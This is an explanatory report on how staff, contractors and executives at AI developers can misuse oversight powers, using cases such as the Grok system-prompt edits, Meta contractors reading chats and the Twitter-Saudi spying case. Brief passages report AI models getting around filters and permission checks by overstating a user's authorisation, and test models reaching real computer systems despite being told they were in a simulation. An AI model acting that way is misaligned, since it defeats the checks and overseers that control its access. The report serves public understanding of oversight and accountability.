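# Insider misuse of oversight powers at AI developers, and the remedies against it

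## What powers do people inside an AI developer hold, and when is their use misuse?

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and offers them to others, usually as a chatbot or as a service that other companies build on. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some people who work there can read what users type, change how the model answers, decide who may use it and see what their colleagues do with it. The company grants these oversight powers for safety or to keep the service running, and using them for another purpose is misuse.

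### One model, from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a convenient example because the company documented most of the steps in its development. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Engineers choose the texts the model learns from and then the behavior that training rewards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's abilities and tests, describes the later part of this work as fitting the model to a written "constitution". An engineer with access to the training data or the rewards could make the model depart from the constitution without editing the document. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on an existing model, gives the same power on a smaller scale.

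Crowd workers also take part, hired by outside firms to compare the model's answers and try to provoke bad ones. Each can do little, but there are many of them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's platforms for human feedback, and the vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them.

During training, Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals. Testers need it because they can't measure how much a model could help someone make a virus if it refuses to discuss the subject. The lack of refusals also makes this version risky to keep. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) judge in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the practice substantially raises the potential for misuse by insiders.

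Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended. It had never before done such a review ahead of internal deployment. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's own systems, and did not cover what staff might do with it.

Definitions of internal deployment differ. Meta's, one of several presented in Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), covers only models that nobody outside Meta's personnel can use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to such definitions because they exclude a model that is sold publicly but also writes training data or maintains core infrastructure inside the company. A broad definition is more useful for insider misuse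 because an employee may have a version of a public product with fewer restrictions. It covers any use a developer makes of a model inside the company, often before public release and sometimes without one.

Insiders can use the strongest models before the public does. Delaney and colleagues put this period at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, three weeks for GPT-5 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview, and they conclude that it has shortened. But the GPT-5 figure is a minimum, because it counts only the time that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access before the launch. OpenAI may have used the model for longer. Some models have no planned release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff made heavy use of one such model, apparently stronger than anything the company sold, for coding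 and for generating data. Delaney and colleagues think this could become more common, because releasing a model that speeds up a developer's own research would speed up its competitors' research too.

Developers also give outsiders access to models before release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organizations, to test it for dangers such as cyberattack and manipulation. Such testers can get more access than any customer. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have supplied British and American government institutes with non-public versions of their safety filters so that officials could look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a state body, tested a later model, Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off and a live internet connection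 that was provided deliberately.

The people who write up the results also hold power, because regulators and the public seldom have another source. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not treat the human feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. In August, the company corrected that assessment after finding a serious gap there. The Next Web's account gives no sign of bad faith, but an outside reader in February could not have told whether the omission was deliberate.

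Staff at an AI developer decide who gets access to its models and with which safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a successor, released in September 2026 in two forms with identical weights. Fable is for everyone and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Some of those filters are relaxed in Mythos, which is for people and organizations that the company has vetted. Anthropic has described the vetting for an earlier exemption from its filters as a manual check of the organization's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security.

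Developers can also steer a released model through its system prompt, the instructions it receives before any user's message. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat site improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A few lines can also do harm just as quickly. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gave different answers after edits to its system prompt that the company later called unauthorized.

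Once the public is using a model, the developer watches for abuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles worrying ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context, including the user's behavior over time, with limits on what they may see. They can dismiss the matter or escalate it for closer investigation. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account and tries to close any others the user has. It notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. Banned users can appeal, but the appeal goes to OpenAI itself.

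Reviewers can read only what the company has kept. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving toward storing data from its most capable models for 30 days, because an attack may be spread across requests that each look harmless and can be recognized only when read together. This is a good reason to store the data, but doing so also means that an insider could read more people's messages.

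The last power is over the developer's own staff, whom it watches to some extent when it monitors the models they use. Anthropic monitors the work its models do for its employees. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model getting around filters or permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. A reviewer can't judge whether the model overstated an authorization without seeing what the employee wrote.

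### Why the same access protects and harms

Abolishing these powers would remove the risk of their misuse but leave the developer with a worse problem. OpenAI says it keeps humans in the review of conversations because automated systems can detect signs of danger but can't fully determine intent. A reviewer has to read the text to tell a planned shooting from a crime novel, and someone with that access can read other people's conversations too. Whether the access protects people or harms them depends on the person using it. The table lists the protective use of each power beside its abuse.

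| Oversight power | What it is for | The same access, misused |
|---|---|---|
| Train or fine-tune a model | Correct faults and teach refusals | Build in a hidden bias toward one person or group |
| Edit the system prompt | Repair bad behavior quickly | Slant the answers that all users get |
| Set or lift safety filters | Block dangerous help; let vetted researchers work | Open dangerous abilities to a friend or a buyer |
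| Use a helpful-only version | Measure what the model can really do | Obtain help that the public model refuses |
| Read flagged conversations | Tell threats from fiction | Spy on a former partner, a rival or a journalist |
| Close accounts or call the police | Stop an attacker | Silence or frighten a critic |
| Grant early access | Give testers and defenders time to prepare | Sell or give away a head start |
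| Report test results | Warn regulators and the public | Hide a danger that would delay a launch |
| Monitor staff | Catch theft and sabotage | Hunt for the colleague who complained |

### Insiders, misuse and four cases

The US cybersecurity agency CISA counts as an insider anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* mentions contractors, vendors and even repair staff. For AI developers, a somewhat narrower definition is enough: an insider is an employee, contractor or other person whom the developer has given access to its systems, data or premises. This includes crowd workers and government testers, but not hackers without inside help or ordinary customers, who have access only to the product.

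CISA's definition of an insider threat fits this subject less well because it requires harm to the organization. An executive who has a critic's conversations read for the company's benefit wrongs the critic but doesn't harm the company, at least until the story comes out. Misuse is therefore better defined as using an oversight power for a purpose other than the one the developer granted it for, whether or not anyone broke a rule or bypassed an access control.

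AI systems that act on their own are a different problem. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that organizations with high stakes should treat the models themselves as insider risks, since a model can also use its authorized access to do harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents of that general kind. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models got into real computer systems. Some controls, such as logging and tight permissions, work against both human misuse and harmful actions by models. The legal remedies for misuse mostly do not apply to models, because they require a person who used a power for a wrong purpose. Delaney and colleagues cover both problems and ask developers for a separate safety argument on each.

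Human conduct falls into four cases, the simplest of which is breaking into something off limits. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software call a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview was accessible to them for about two weeks. These contractors were insiders, but they resemble ordinary intruders in that their jobs did not include the access they took.

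People can also use permitted access for a wrong purpose. For example, a reviewer whose job is to read flagged conversations might open one because she recognizes her former husband's name. She needs no stolen credential, because the system is designed to give her access.

An improper order involves at least two people. For example, an executive might tell an engineer to add a sentence to the system prompt so that the model describes the executive's other business favorably, and the engineer, who edits that prompt every week, might add it. Or a manager might describe it as a leak inquiry when asking the security team to find out which employee has been talking to a reporter.

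Finally, an honest mistake is not misuse, because nobody has used a power for a wrong purpose. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, and the recording of flagged traffic, for all traffic on its human feedback platforms, some 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a later review found no clearly concerning misuse, though a mistake of this size can make it easier for someone else to misuse a power. Negligence is harder to classify. CISA distinguishes it from accident because a negligent person knows the policy and ignores it, and such an insider may well owe damages without having misused anything.

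### Why wrong purposes and improper orders trouble the law

Many computer-crime laws depend on authorized access, meaning whether a person had permission to enter a system or file and whether they went beyond it. That test fits the contractors with the API key well, but it doesn't fit the reviewer, who had permission but used it for the wrong reason. An audit log (a record of who opened or changed what, and when) will not show her reason, so this entry looks like all her others. Proving the case requires evidence from elsewhere, for instance that no alert had sent her to that conversation, or that she repeated its contents to a friend.

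Discretion makes misuse even harder to prove. OpenAI describes its criteria for going to the police as flexible, and reasonably explains that a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. But flexible criteria can make a malicious referral look the same in the records as an overcautious one.

When an order is improper, the permission to act comes from the company's own leadership. The engineer had authority to edit the prompt and an instruction to do so, while the executive who knew the purpose never touched the system. The company would normally be the one to complain, but here it would have to complain about its own leaders. Requiring a second person's approval may not help either, if both people answer to the executive who gave the order.

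A private company may decide how its product talks, and an employee who carries out that decision is doing their job. Much of what looks like an improper order is business policy that somebody dislikes. The better test of misuse is probably whether the company openly changed what the power is for. If it tells users that staff read conversations only to enforce its rules, and an executive then has staff read them for gossip, the order departs from the company's declared purpose. The test gives no clear answer when the declared purpose is as broad as "improving our services", and many real disputes are likely to involve purposes that broad.

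### Who misuses the power, and who suffers

The law treats the same act differently depending on who did it. A contractor may be employed, and perhaps vetted, by another firm, so responsibility is split between that firm and the developer. Engineers are fewer but have much deeper access, in some cases to the model's weights. Executives may need no access of their own as long as others obey them. When the person is a visiting official, such as a government tester with an unfiltered model, separate rules on official liability apply, which hold public officials or the state responsible for abuse of public powers.

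The victims of misuse also vary. When an insider steals weights or sabotages a model, the victim is the developer, which has the logs, the lawyers and a strong reason to go to the prosecutor. Users who lose their privacy or their accounts are in a much weaker position, because the company holds the proof and they may never learn that anything happened. If they do find out, the obvious course is to sue the insider or the employer. A slanted or unsafe model harms the public, but perhaps too little per person for anyone to sue, which leaves regulators to act, or shareholders where the leadership itself is at fault. Colleagues can be victims of surveillance at work. They are also the people most likely to notice an improper order, and whether they speak up depends a good deal on how well the law protects them afterwards.

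## How can the power to read users' conversations be abused?

AI developers store users' chatbot conversations, which can feel private, and some of their staff can open them. Most conversations are never read by a person because there are too many. The rest reach human readers by several routes, and different insiders see them depending on the route.

### How a conversation reaches a human reader

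The best-known way staff come to read users' conversations is automatic flagging, in which software picks out worrying conversations and queues them for trained reviewers. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*, quotes OpenAI's August 2025 statement that a small team read the flagged conversations. OpenAI said in the same statement that it did not report users to the police if they were a danger only to themselves, because it considered such conversations uniquely private. A reviewer may also return to the same account when the user appeals a ban or somebody else complains.

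People may read a conversation to rate the quality of the answers, even if nothing in it looks suspicious. Developers sample ordinary conversations and pay people, often through outside vendors, to do the rating. OpenAI tells users on its help pages that it may send portions of their content to service providers for labeling and safety work. A user whose question about a rash is sampled will probably never know.

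Engineers may have to read users' conversations when something goes wrong, such as when the model answers in the wrong language or a customer asks for support. This access is probably harder to supervise than a review queue, because the engineer often decides what to search for.

Finally, the law can compel a developer to hand over users' conversations, through a police warrant or a court order sought by a party to a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers have sought large numbers of ChatGPT logs in their copyright case against OpenAI, which resisted on grounds of user privacy. Such demands let both the staff who find and copy the records and the lawyers who receive them read users' conversations.

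### What the companies allow

OpenAI limits access to users' conversations to a small number of authorized staff and to service providers bound by confidentiality. They may view conversations only as needed for reasons the company has listed: investigating abuse or a security incident, providing customer support, handling legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improving its models.

Anthropic's rule for consumers in 2025 was narrower. Its employees could not read conversations unless users agreed to share them as feedback or the company was enforcing its usage policy. For enforcement, only designated members of the safety team could read them, and only if they needed to know.

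Google took nearly the opposite approach with its Gemini chatbot. In its 2025 privacy notice, it told users that human reviewers, some employed by outside firms, read a portion of chats to improve the service, and advised them not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google disconnected those chats from the user's account before review and kept them for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals. Meta gave less detail in the terms for its AI products, reserving the right to review conversations by machine or by hand.

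The four policies differ most on whether people may read the chats of users whom nobody suspects of anything. Anthropic mostly ruled this out unless the user had agreed, while Google treated it as routine. But all four policies work as instructions to staff. Users cannot look up who has opened their conversations or why, and "improving the service" is broad enough to justify a great deal of reading.

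### What Meta's contractors saw

Contract workers have given the most detailed public account of reading users' conversations. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarizes Business Insider's interviews with four people who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. Meta had hired them through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier. They said they saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that some users talked to the chatbot as they would to a friend or romantic partner and sent it selfies or explicit photos. They also said unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other Silicon Valley clients.

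Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data, limits what contractors see and tells them how to handle what they do see. It added that contractors on projects to personalize its AI may see certain personal information as part of their work, and that sharing or misusing it breaks company rules.

The two accounts are compatible, because Meta did not deny that personal details appear in conversations, and four workers cannot establish how often they do. Smith reports no case in which a contractor misused these details, so this is evidence only that they were exposed. Removing the account name before review, as Google does, does not remove every identifying detail, because users type their own names, and those of their relatives and bosses, into the conversation.

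These problems predate chatbots. Smith recalls 2019 reports that Apple's contractors regularly heard very sensitive recordings from the voice assistant Siri, and that thousands of Amazon workers transcribed clips from Alexa.

### The possible abuses, and what the record supports

The simplest motive is curiosity about a neighbor or a celebrity. An insider who is stalking someone may return to the same account for months, and would find more in a chat history than in most other records, since people tell chatbots about their health, fears and relationships. Insiders could also sell what they read, or tell a government who is behind an anonymous account. Those who can act on accounts as well as read them could ban a critic or report someone they dislike to the police.

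The public record up to late 2026 documents wide access, disputed decisions and some serious lapses at AI developers. There seems to be no confirmed public case of an employee reading a user's chats for any of the purposes just described. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because victims seldom find out and a company that dismisses an employee for snooping has little reason to announce it.

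The main reason to expect abuse is the record of older technology firms, whose staff had similar powers over email, social media and, in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon's camera company Ring, video from customers' homes. Stalking and spying for a state are both well documented at such firms. The precedents for malicious bans and police reports are weaker, and that risk is largely inferred from how much discretion reviewers have.

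### The Google engineer of 2010

In July 2010 Google dismissed a 27-year-old site reliability engineer at its office near Seattle. His job was to help keep services running, and it gave him broad access to users' accounts. Gawker, the gossip site that broke the story that September, reported that he had looked into the accounts of at least four teenagers he knew through a local technology group.

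According to Gawker, a 15-year-old boy would not tell the engineer his new girlfriend's name. The engineer took her name and number from the call records of the boy's Google Voice account, then taunted the boy with them and threatened to call her. When another teenager blocked him on Google's chat service, he used his access to unblock himself. Gawker found no sign of a sexual motive, and the engineer seems to have enjoyed showing what he could do.

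Google confirmed that it had dismissed the engineer for breaking its privacy policies, though it did not confirm each incident. It promised to spend much more time auditing its logs, but said a limited number of people would always need such access to run its systems properly. It also acknowledged that it had previously dismissed another employee for a privacy breach. According to Gawker, Google acted after someone reported the engineer. His victims knew what he had done because he told them, so he might have kept his job for longer if he had said nothing.

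### Twitter and Saudi Arabia

The second precedent, described in the federal appeals court opinion *United States v. Abouammo* (9th Cir. 2024), involves money and a foreign government. Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In June 2014 he met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. In London that December, Binasaker gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed an anonymous account, @mujtahidd, that accused the royal family of corruption.

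Abouammo then opened that account repeatedly from December 2014 to February 2015 in an internal tool called Profile Viewer. The tool displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, the network addresses that can help to locate a person. In February, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had opened in his father's name. In March, Abouammo wrote to Binasaker that "we will delete evil my brother", which suggests that the help he offered may have gone beyond looking people up. Two more payments of $100,000 each followed after Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015.

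Twitter's records proved that Abouammo had accessed the accounts, but not what he did with the information. He and Binasaker had used an encrypted messaging service, and investigators never recovered the messages. The trial judge found no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed anything on, but did find a significant amount of circumstantial evidence, including the money.

A second employee, Ali Alzabarah, repeatedly opened the same account after meeting Binasaker in May 2015. Twitter's managers confronted him, and he left the country the next day and resigned by email on the way, according to the US Department of Justice's 2019 announcement of the charges, *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. Prosecutors believed he was in Saudi Arabia, and the charges against him remain unproved.

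The harm to users could be severe. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, a Red Cross aid worker, over a satirical Twitter account, and that he had since disappeared. The Ninth Circuit does not link his arrest to any particular lookup.

In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, fraud and money laundering, and acquitted him on five. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in December 2024 but vacated the sentence, and he left prison in June 2025. A year later the Supreme Court unanimously threw out his conviction for falsifying a document, because he had made a fake invoice for FBI agents at his home in Seattle and prosecutors should have tried him on that count there, not in California (Raymond, 2026, *US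 Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). The ruling, *Ahmad Abouammo v. United States* (2026), left the other five convictions in place and returned the case to the Ninth Circuit.

### How much reviewers decide

Two disputes at OpenAI provide some information about the people who read flagged chats, although neither involves spying on a user. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in a California court in April 2026, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. Her case includes emails he exchanged with OpenAI and secretly copied to her.

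On August 28, 2025, OpenAI told him that it was closing his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company replied the same day that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the decision and would consider no further appeals. On August 29 it said that it had closed the account by mistake, apologized and restored his access. In November the woman reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and, she says, never wrote to her again. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats.

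These are allegations, and the weakest is about what the reviewer saw. The complaint describes a member of the safety team restoring an account that contained chats with titles such as "Violence list expansion". But the plaintiff had not read the chat logs when she sued. She took the titles from a screenshot that the account's user sent in late September, almost a month after the account was restored, and those chats may not have existed in August. The logs could settle this. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on April 13 a judge ordered OpenAI to give them to her lawyers within days and to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6. OpenAI said that it had already suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the report she sent in November.

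Even so, the emails show that OpenAI reached opposite conclusions about one account within a day and gave no reason for either. The reversal may have been sensible or careless. The user would have received the same message if a reviewer had restored the account as a favor to a friend.

The other dispute is about OpenAI's decision not to call the police. In June 2025 its systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, adds that some of them saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the police. OpenAI closed the account but did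 not report it, because it judged that the activity did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only later. In February 2026, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself.

OpenAI has defended the high threshold by arguing that broader alerts could also cause harm. The argument is serious, because many people write violent fiction or vent their anger to a chatbot, and a visit from armed police can end badly. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless apologized to the town that the police had not been alerted.

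Who made the decision is still in dispute. Fortune attributes it to the group of employees, and The Decoder to management. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes thirty complaints filed in September by people who were present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police and that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the decision and said that the investigators report to Kwon himself. Later that month, British Columbia also sued OpenAI over the failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). No court had ruled on these claims when the complaints became public, and the plaintiffs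 make the central one "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove.

### Why failing to act is usually something else

A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation and wrongly decides that it is harmless isn't misusing the power, because they are using it for its intended purpose. The mistake may still have terrible results, and Doe's lawsuit includes a negligence claim.

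The Tumbler Ridge allegations are closer to the boundary between error and misuse. If investigators applied the company's threshold and judged that the case fell below it, they made at worst a grave error. If executives stopped a warranted report to spare the company embarrassment, that would be misuse of a safety power, even though the only visible result was that no report was made. Either account would explain the missing report, so the case depends on internal messages and testimony.

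Fixing one of these two problems can make the other worse. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that such cases expose the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A reporting duty would make it harder for executives to bury a case. It would probably also lead more staff to read more conversations and send more names to the police, which would give malicious or nervous reviewers more opportunities to do harm. Narrow reporting criteria and an outside check on referrals would reduce that danger, but staff would still read just as many conversations.

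### Studying patterns without opening chats

Developers can avoid some of this reading. They often want to know what people in general use a model for, and they can find out without seeing anyone's messages. Anthropic built a system for this purpose called Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues at the company described in December 2024.

Clio first has a model summarize each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings. A model gives each group a title and description, and the system discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. Another automated check looks for any remaining private information. The analyst sees a map of topics and their sizes, such as a large group of people asking for help with web programming, but no transcripts.

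In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial chats whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio identified the right topic 94% of the time. Anthropic has also used it to find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, although each conversation looked innocent on its own.

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions and on the size thresholds, neither of which provides a mathematical guarantee. In 2025 Google researchers led by Daogao Liu proposed a similar system, Urania, that uses differential privacy to provide one. It adds enough randomness that including or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, apart from a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and an observer learns little about whether a given record was there. The randomness also makes the results less detailed. The strength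 of the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each conversation is a record, the bound for a user who contributed ten of them grows to *e*^10, about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee.

Both systems omit rare events by design. Clio would discard a lone user planning an attack because the group is too small, and a topic description is not enough to decide whether to call the police. People therefore still have to read flagged conversations. The original chats also stay on the developer's servers for as long as its retention rules allow, and an employee with access can open them directly without using Clio.

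## How can the power to change a model be abused?

The quickest way to change a model's behavior is to edit its system prompt, because one new sentence affects all users at once without retraining. The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Grok also replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network X, where people ask it to check claims and settle arguments, so a slant in its answers reaches a large audience.

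### February 2025: an instruction to protect the owner

In February 2025, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. He also said that Musk had no part in it and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. He thought the system was working as it should, because xAI let users read its prompts.

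He was right about the openness, since outsiders caught the edit by reading it. But his account means that a single employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner without any colleague approving it first.

Removing the line did not bring back all the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder suspected less visible controls, such as fine-tuning, but an ordinary model update or different search results could also have caused the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

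### May 2025: the "white genocide" replies

For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk had helped to spread. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got such an answer when she sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true. She told the Associated Press that the answers made nearly identical points, while a chatbot's answers normally vary (AP report in Newsday, 2025). She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far too often.

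xAI gave its explanation late the next day. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, it said, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change broke company policy, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing review of code changes.

This account of the mechanism is believable. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who also pointed to the system prompt as the obvious place to make the edit for someone in a hurry who didn't care about side effects. Those side effects exposed the edit. If Grok had slanted only its answers to questions about South Africa, users might have taken much longer to notice.

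xAI did not say who made the change, why, or how they got past the review. Nor did it disclose what happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. A supposed text of the edit circulated, but it came from Grok itself, and Platformer warned that chatbots often make such things up.

### Was there a rogue employee?

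Many observers doubted that an employee had acted alone. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* points out that Musk had a motive. The day before, he had shared a video of white crosses along a South African road. The original poster said each cross stood for a murdered white farmer, but when users asked Grok about the video, it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo also notes that 3:15 a.m. in California was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land, so the hour doesn't rule him out.

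Gizmodo says none of this is proof and suggests that staff may instead have wanted to tilt Grok in their boss's favor after watching it contradict him. xAI's statement also points toward an employee, because the company promised checks to stop "xAI employees" from editing the prompt without review. The February and May edits both favored Musk's interests or opinions, but employees who know what the owner would like may make such edits without an order from him.

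The remedy depends on who decided to make the edit. If an employee evaded review to push a political message, that person misused the power to edit the prompt, and the company can dismiss or sue them. If Musk ordered the edit, "unauthorized" might mean only that somebody skipped a procedure he could have waived. xAI has not published its records of code changes. They would probably show which account made the edit, but they would not contain an order given by telephone.

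### July 2025: a faulty update, and edits the owner wanted

In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. This time xAI blamed no individual. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced the posts to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 that accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot on X offline.

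xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones had caused the trouble. It blamed three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and the other two told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply as a human would. In a thread full of hate speech, Grok had therefore joined in. If this explanation is right, the incident was an honest mistake and not misuse. It may be incomplete, though. The independent researcher Simon Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objected that a change of prompt can't push other companies' models into such language, and that Grok's safety training must also have been weak.

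Somebody had nevertheless written those instructions, and at the time xAI was trying to make Grok less "woke". When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Musk also worked on the prompt himself. In a July 12 post included in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem there.

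The New York Times measured the effects of such edits in an analysis summarized in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts that xAI had used over the months. By July 11 the edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so a prompt can't easily override everything a model has learned. A version for businesses that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

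Under the prompt of May 16, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for saying that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, which several studies support. In July, after xAI told it to be politically incorrect, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

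The best-measured shift in Grok's politics therefore came from edits that the owner wanted, not from a rogue employee. It is hard to say whether these edits were misuse. Musk announced some of them publicly, but xAI kept advertising Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", and users who believed the advertising did not know that its politics had been changed.

### What became of the promised fixes

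After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised to prevent employees from changing the prompts without review and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI began publishing its system prompts at once. It was then more open than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). But the published history was incomplete when it was first seriously needed, within two months. Willison searched it for the line about political correctness that xAI blamed in July, and the line wasn't there. He called xAI's process of updating the page by hand "clearly not adequate" and recommended automating it. xAI published the repaired prompt and, for a while, later edits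 too.

xAI seems to have stopped keeping its promise to publish Grok's system prompts. As of September 2026, the collection of prompts on its GitHub page had not been updated since November 18, 2025, though the company had released several new versions of Grok in that time. It may have kept the same prompts for all of them, but that seems unlikely. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

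Outsiders can't check the other two promises as easily. The July incident is weak evidence that the monitoring team works, because xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, yet the update stayed live until the afternoon. xAI has had no publicly confirmed case of an employee evading prompt review since May 2025. That may mean the new checks work, or that nobody has made another edit obvious enough to attract attention.

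### Changes made in training

Reading a model's prompt doesn't show anything about what the model learned in training. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Willison and others noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question, such as one about Israel and Gaza. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own, but that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead.

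According to this account, nobody had told Grok to look up Musk's opinions. Users found out that it did because the searches appeared on their screens. If the model had learned Musk's opinions and repeated them as its own, users would have seen no searches.

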